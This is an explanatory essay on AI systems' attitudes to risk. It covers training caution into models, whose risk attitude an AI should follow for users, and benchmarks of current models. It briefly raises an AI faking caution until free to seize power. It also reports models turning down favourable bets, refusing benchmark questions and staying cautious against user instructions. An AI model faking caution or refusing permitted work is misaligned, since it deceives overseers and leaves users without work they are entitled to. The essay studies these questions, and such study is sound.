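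The main uncertainty is whether an AI that learned caution with small sums would also be cautious when choosing whether to take over the world, a choice nobody can safely use for training. An AI that already had large ambitions might also fake caution until it was free to act. Thornley and MacAskill hope that training can instil caution before an AI understands its situation well enough to fake it, but they call such predictions speculative.

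Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) tested the first part of this question in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model, on hypothetical gambles with prizes of up to $100. They then offered it a choice between a safer option that stood for cooperation and a riskier one that stood for rebellion, with imaginary prizes far larger than the world economy.

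| Training method | Cooperative choices at astronomical stakes |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| Worked examples of correct choices | about 70% |
| The same, with some exact ties among the examples | about 70% |
| Pairs of better and worse answers | 52% |
| Adding a fixed vector to the model's internal activity | 39% |

Zhang and colleagues found similar effects in four other models. The caution partly persisted when the stakes rose by 98 orders of magnitude, but the model still picked the risky option about 30% of the time, which they acknowledge is too often for a reliable safeguard. The test also measures only how a model answers when someone describes a gamble to it, so it does not show what an AI with its own goals would do if it saw a real opportunity to seize power.

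*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) tried describing a cautious character to a model instead of giving it examples. Each of the twelve descriptions had 8 to 13 traits, such as being content with enough and valuing money by the CARA function with α = 0.01. One copy of the model had a description in its prompt. A second copy, without the description, answered 960 open-ended questions about decisions and was trained to answer more like the first. None of the questions used the test's format, a menu of gambles.

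The next table gives the rate of cooperative choices for each model's best description. The first three columns of results average over medium, high and astronomical stakes.

| Model | Before training | After training | With the description in the prompt | After training, astronomical stakes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 44% | 54% | 85% | 44% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19% | 39% | 86% | 31% |
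| Gemma-4-12B | 10% | 86% | 87% | 87% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 14% | 91% | 88% | 97% |

All four models could play the character when given the description, but only the two Gemma models fully learned it. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because Dhoot and colleagues picked each model's best description using the same test results. For Gemma-4-31B, the twelve descriptions produced rates between 45% and 91%. In all four models, statements such as "I am risk-averse" worked better on average than rules for specific situations.

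The models ranked differently when Dhoot and colleagues changed the format, for example by hiding the choice inside a larger task or replacing probabilities with words such as "likely". On four such tests, the Qwen models made the right choice 90% and 95% of the time on average, compared with 46% to 57% for Qwen models trained on examples in the original format. The Gemma models did so 77% and 75% of the time, and at least one of the example-based methods did better on each. A model's score on a menu of gambles is therefore a poor guide to how cautious it will be elsewhere.

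Gemma-4-31B, which had the best score on the menus, also became far too cautious. When asked to divide a budget between a gamble and safety, it put too little into the gamble in all 64 cases. Its median choice was to put in nothing, although the CARA rule called for at least 8% each time. It also refused all 64 favourable bets in a test of whether it had learned the intended degree of caution. An AI like this might prefer a small, safe theft to a larger but less certain payment.

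Training left general knowledge almost unchanged and only modestly affected the models' stated interest in power. But it made all four models more likely to prefer a smaller reward now to a larger one later. Averaged over the twelve descriptions, how often they did so rose from 33% to 72% in Qwen3.8-27B and from 7% to 26% in Gemma-4-31B. Part of the rise in the Qwen model may come from the training method, since a description of someone who looks after a mineral collection raised the rate to 53%. That description did not raise the rate in the Gemma model, which suggests that the cautious character itself caused the rise there.

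This side effect matters because Thornley and MacAskill want to delay payment for work that humans cannot yet evaluate. A five-year delay raises the payment from $394 to about $633 for an AI that discounts at 10% a year, and to about $3,000 for one that discounts at 50%. Both amounts are affordable, but no promise of later payment would influence an AI that cared only about immediate rewards.

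## Whose attitude to risk should an AI follow when it acts for many people?

Thornley and MacAskill's proposal is about how cautious an AI is with its own money. But most of the risks AI systems take fall on other people, who differ in how much risk they accept. A self-driving car or a trading program chooses on somebody's behalf, and Johanna Thoma calls the question of who that is the "moral proxy problem". The system may stand in for its user, or for whoever would otherwise have made that one choice. Or it may stand in for a designer or regulator, who fixes the choices of thousands of systems at once.

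In one of Thoma's cases, an AI system that runs a rescue centre can send a team to one of two accidents. At the first, the team is certain to save one person. At the second, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and otherwise saves nobody. The second option saves 1.5 people on average, so it has the higher expected value if all lives count equally. Thoma expects that many human coordinators would choose the first, and sees nothing irrational or immoral in that. A system that stands in for the coordinator should therefore be able to make the same choice. But designers usually give a system a numerical objective and train it to maximize the expected total, which makes it risk-neutral about that objective. In effect, they adopt the designer's point of view instead of the coordinator's, often without noticing that they are choosing between them.

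### A thousand rescues

Compared with the sure rescue, the risky one gains two lives or loses one, in the same proportions as Samuelson's bet. Over 1,000 independent cases, always choosing the sure rescue saves 1,000 people. Always choosing the risky one saves 1,500 on average, with a standard deviation of

3 × √(1,000 × ½ × ½) ≈ 47

Even a result ten standard deviations below the average would save more than 1,000 people. The chance of saving fewer than 1,000 is about 1 in 10^26.

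Thoma's other case concerns a self-driving car. If it stays in its lane, it has a 0.3% chance of killing a person stumbling at the roadside. If it changes lanes, it has a 0.1% chance of killing two people in another car. Many people would stay in the lane to rule out killing two people. But over 100,000 such situations, staying kills 300 people on average and changing lanes kills 200, and the chance that changing lanes kills more is only about 1 in 10,000.

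Drivers sometimes have reason to accept a common rule because everyone gains from coordination, as when cars drive in a way that prevents traffic jams. That reason doesn't apply here, because one car's behavior doesn't affect the risks another faces. A designer who imposes risk neutrality therefore overrules cautious users without any gain from coordination.

The designer's argument also depends on a clear difference in expected value. If the chance of saving three people were 34%, the risky policy would still be better on average, but over 1,000 cases it would have about a one in three chance of saving fewer people than the cautious policy.

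The assumption of independence matters even more. Copies of one system may all misjudge the same kind of accident, so their rescues tend to fail together. If the correlation between any two cases is ρ, the standard deviation for n cases is 1.5 × √(n + n(n − 1)ρ). The table gives results for 1,000 cases, using a bell curve for the middle row.

| Correlation between cases | Standard deviation | Chance of saving fewer than 1,000 |
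|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47 | about 1 in 10^26 |
| 0.1 | 476 | about 15% |
| 1 | 1,500 | 50% |

With a correlation of 0.1, adding more cases would hardly reduce the 15%. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) describes such correlations as common among automated systems and gives the example of sudden crashes in markets dominated by high-speed trading programs.

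Comparing totals also leaves out who bears the risk. Suppose the one person and the three are the only victims. Someone who does not know which of the four they will be has a 25% chance of rescue under the cautious policy and a 37.5% chance under the risky one. Even a very cautious person would want the risky policy. But if the lone victims usually live in remote villages, the villagers know in advance that the risky policy will leave them without help. They have not accepted that trade, and the larger total does not compensate them. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's condition that a risk is acceptable only as part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. The risky policy meets this condition for people who do not know which victim they will be, but not for the villagers.

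Thoma leaves the proxy problem open. One reason to favour the user's perspective is that reasonable people disagree about risk, so companies and governments should perhaps not impose one attitude on everyone. Users also see the harm at close range and may feel responsible for it. The reason to favour the designer's perspective is that the designer does decide thousands of cases at once, and ignoring the total would mean accepting deaths that another design would almost certainly have prevented. Thoma thinks this conflict makes it harder to divide responsibility between designers and users. It seems unfair to blame designers for the total deaths caused by cars that were as cautious as their users wanted, or to blame users for gambles that make sense only across thousands of cars.

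### When a person's attitude is unknown

A system that tries to follow its users' attitudes to risk will often have to choose for people whose attitudes it does not know. Buchak proposes that when we choose for someone else, we should use their attitude to risk if we know it and otherwise assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. She infers that someone who chooses for a group should defer to its most cautious reasonable members.

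Buchak supports the principle with an example. A carpool driver discovers that the back seatbelts are broken. The driver needs everyone's permission to set off anyway, but needs no permission to fix the belts and arrive late, even if it turns out that all the passengers would have preferred to take the risk.

Clatterbuck and colleagues object that this principle counts the harm of exposing people to a loss but not the harm of depriving them of a gain. A client whose financial planner is too cautious can reasonably complain about having a smaller chance of a large pension. Giving more weight to the possible loss is already a strong form of risk aversion, so the principle will not persuade anyone who does not share that attitude.

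The principle also depends on how much caution is reasonable. In the rescue case, an agent that follows Buchak's theory with r(p) = p² takes the risky option only if its chance of success is above 58%. With r(p) = p³, the chance must be above 69%. The principle also doesn't specify whether to evaluate each rescue separately or all of them together. For a single rescue, the agent with r(p) = p² values the 50% chance of saving three at 0.75 lives and prefers the sure rescue. For 1,000 independent rescues, it values the risky policy at about 1,473 lives and prefers it.

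### A fitted agent or a ready-made tool

Clatterbuck and colleagues present two models of how an AI could relate to its user's attitude to risk. A proxy agent copies its user's attitude as closely as it can. An off-the-shelf tool has an attitude that its developer set, and the user chooses among several tools with known risk profiles.

Pension plans already offer this second kind of choice. In one broker's illustration, $10,000 invested from 1970 to 2014 would have grown to $389,519 in a conservative portfolio and $892,028 in an aggressive one. The conservative portfolio's largest loss was 14%, and the aggressive one's was 44.4%. Developers could publish similar records for AI travel assistants, such as how many flights their users miss and how long they wait at airports. They can't publish such a record for an agent fitted to one person.

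The choice between the models depends partly on whether people care only about results, which favours tools, or also about risk itself, which favours proxies. Suppose a financial adviser makes a reckless bet with a cautious client's savings and wins. If the client cares only about money, the adviser hasn't harmed them. If the client also cares about not having their savings put at risk, the adviser has harmed them despite the profit.

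Whose attitude to risk an AI should follow also depends on its job. An assistant that writes emails and arranges meetings in its user's name should act roughly as the user would, while an investment program need only invest well. In either case, developers have reasons to set limits, because an AI that drove like a reckless user would endanger other people. Clatterbuck and colleagues also describe compromises, such as an agent that copies its user's attitude to risk only within a permitted range.

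### Why lotteries are a poor guide

A proxy agent needs evidence about its user's attitude to risk. Economists often get such evidence by asking people to choose one gamble from each pair in a list. In a well-known version by Charles Holt and Susan Laury, the safer gamble pays $2.00 or $1.60 and the riskier one pays $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher prize is the same for both gambles and rises from 10% in the first pair to 100% in the tenth. A risk-neutral person picks the safer gamble in the first four pairs and then switches to the riskier one. Between 56% and 81% of Holt and Laury's subjects, depending on the condition, were risk-averse, meaning they switched later.

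Clatterbuck and colleagues advise against fitting an AI to the point at which its user switches, though this would be easy, because the results vary too much with the size of the prizes, the probabilities and the context, and because hypothetical choices predict real ones badly. An AI trained on these choices would probably learn peculiarities of the test. A better formula would not solve the problem, since different people seem to follow different theories of risk even in the same task, and one person may follow different theories at different times. Oprea's results with riskless mirrors also suggest that some of what looks like an attitude to risk in these tasks may be error.

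Asking people directly how willing they are to take risks works better. In a survey of about 22,000 Germans, the answers gave a fairly reliable estimate of people's general attitude to risk, and such self-reports also predicted choices in experiments with real payoffs. Clatterbuck and colleagues therefore suggest starting with a few broad categories of user, which is closer to choosing among ready-made tools than to copying each person precisely.

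Written instructions are another option, but *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) points out that even an AI with no preferences of its own can choose badly for people who cannot fully put theirs into words. It proposes using their past choices instead. In its experiment, AI agents choose lotteries for people in problems similar to ones they have already faced, so it cannot show whether the method works for choosing flights or medical treatment.

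### How current models choose

The models already on sale have attitudes to risk, whatever their developers decide. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, offered language models a choice between sure amounts and a coin flip that paid either half or one and a half times a stated sum. The next table gives the share of the coin flip's expected value that each model would give up to avoid the risk.

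| Model | Expected value of $10 | Expected value of $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | about 10% | about 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | about 5% | about 15% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | about 5% | about 15% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 0% | about 8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | within 4% of zero | within 4% of zero |
| Qwen3-8B | within 4% of zero | within 4% of zero |

Sonnet 5 would thus take about $7.6 million for certain over a coin flip for $5 million or $15 million. The prompt stated the expected value of each gamble, so an arithmetic mistake doesn't explain this caution. It may come from human examples in the training data or from later safety training. Becoming more cautious as the stakes rise can be reasonable. To avoid the gamble, a person with $1 million and logarithmic utility would give up almost none of the expected value at the lowest stakes and 12% at the highest. But a manager who tests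 a model with a small account and then trusts it with a whole fund will find it more cautious with the fund.

Despite this, newer models are mostly closer to risk neutrality than their predecessors. In another test, the models chose between a sure number of tokens and a coin flip for 20 tokens or nothing. The sure amounts were whole numbers, and a risk-neutral model takes the sure option at 10, so its switch from the coin flip to the sure option is placed at about 9.5. GPT-4.1 switched at 7.57, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49.

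The older models usually calculated the expected value correctly but let details of the scenario override it. The newer models often ignore those details. Among answers that maximized expected value, the share that did not discuss the scenario at all rose from 35% in GPT-4o to 93% in GPT-5.6. This suits a designer who wants the best total, but a model that ignores the details may treat doses of medicine the same way it treats dollars.

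Opus 5 is an exception. It was strongly risk-averse in six of 13 realistic scenarios. In one, about how many decisions it could make without human review, it preferred a guaranteed 14 in every 100 to an even chance of 80 or 10. Its choices also varied the most of the four models compared when Mikaelson and colleagues repeated or reworded a question. They call it the most stable model, but its numbers in their table are the highest, and higher numbers mean more variation. When they repeated a question, its switching point had a standard deviation of 0.312 tokens, compared with less than 0.04 for each of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6.

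Some models change their attitude to risk when they choose for someone else. The next table gives the guaranteed number of tokens at which each model switched between taking that amount and taking a coin flip with an expected value of 10 tokens.

| Model | For itself | For a human | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
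| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |
| Four others | 9.5 to 9.6 | 9.5 | 9.5 to 9.6 |

The first four models are cautious when choosing for a person they know nothing about, roughly as Buchak recommends. Llama 4 Maverick takes extra risks for itself but is nearly risk-neutral when choosing for a human. The remaining four, which include GPT-5.6 Sol and Sonnet 5, choose in much the same way for themselves and for a human, so a user who wants them to be cautious on their behalf would have to ask.

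These tests used only even odds, and they do not separate an attitude to risk from a belief that extra money or tokens matter less the more one already has. Newer models can also refuse to answer. Opus 5.5 refused every question about tokens for itself when nothing depended on them, and 69% of the same questions asked on behalf of a human. Opus 5 refused none.

*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026) separates how dangerous a model rates a situation from how it then acts. Six models and 100 people did three tasks: flying a drone, sorting patients by urgency and investing money. Five of the models kept the same order from most to least cautious in all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the least cautious with the drone and the most cautious in the other two. With Grok 4 included, the drone ranking agreed only weakly with the others, so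 the evidence for a general attitude to risk depends on treating that model as an exception. The models' attitudes also covered a narrower range than people's, so letting users choose among existing models would not suit everyone.

### Does alignment training make models cautious?

Thornley and MacAskill would train AIs to be cautious, but other training may make them cautious by accident. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, trained five models on 178 examples of harmless, helpful and honest answers. The increase in caution was largest in Mistral-7B, a small model that had little such training before. In one task, a model has $10 and can bet any part of it, with a 67% chance of losing the stake and a 33% chance of winning two and a half times as much. Each dollar bet gains about 15 cents on average. The training reduced Mistral's average bet from $5.65 to $1.05, and from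 $58.75 to nothing when it had $100.

Instructions did not reliably reverse the change. When Ouyang and colleagues told the models to be risk-loving, the original Mistral bet $8.16 of its $10, but the retrained one still bet nothing. Such a model could not act for a user who wanted to take risks, even if the user said so clearly.

However, the training may have changed more than the model's ethics. Mistral's score on a test of judging sentiment fell from 70% to 17%. The other four models also became more cautious, but their scores changed little. All five are older than the current models Mikaelson and colleagues tested. Developers now train models much more extensively to be harmless, helpful and honest, yet most of the newer models have moved towards risk neutrality, so such training does not always make a model cautious.
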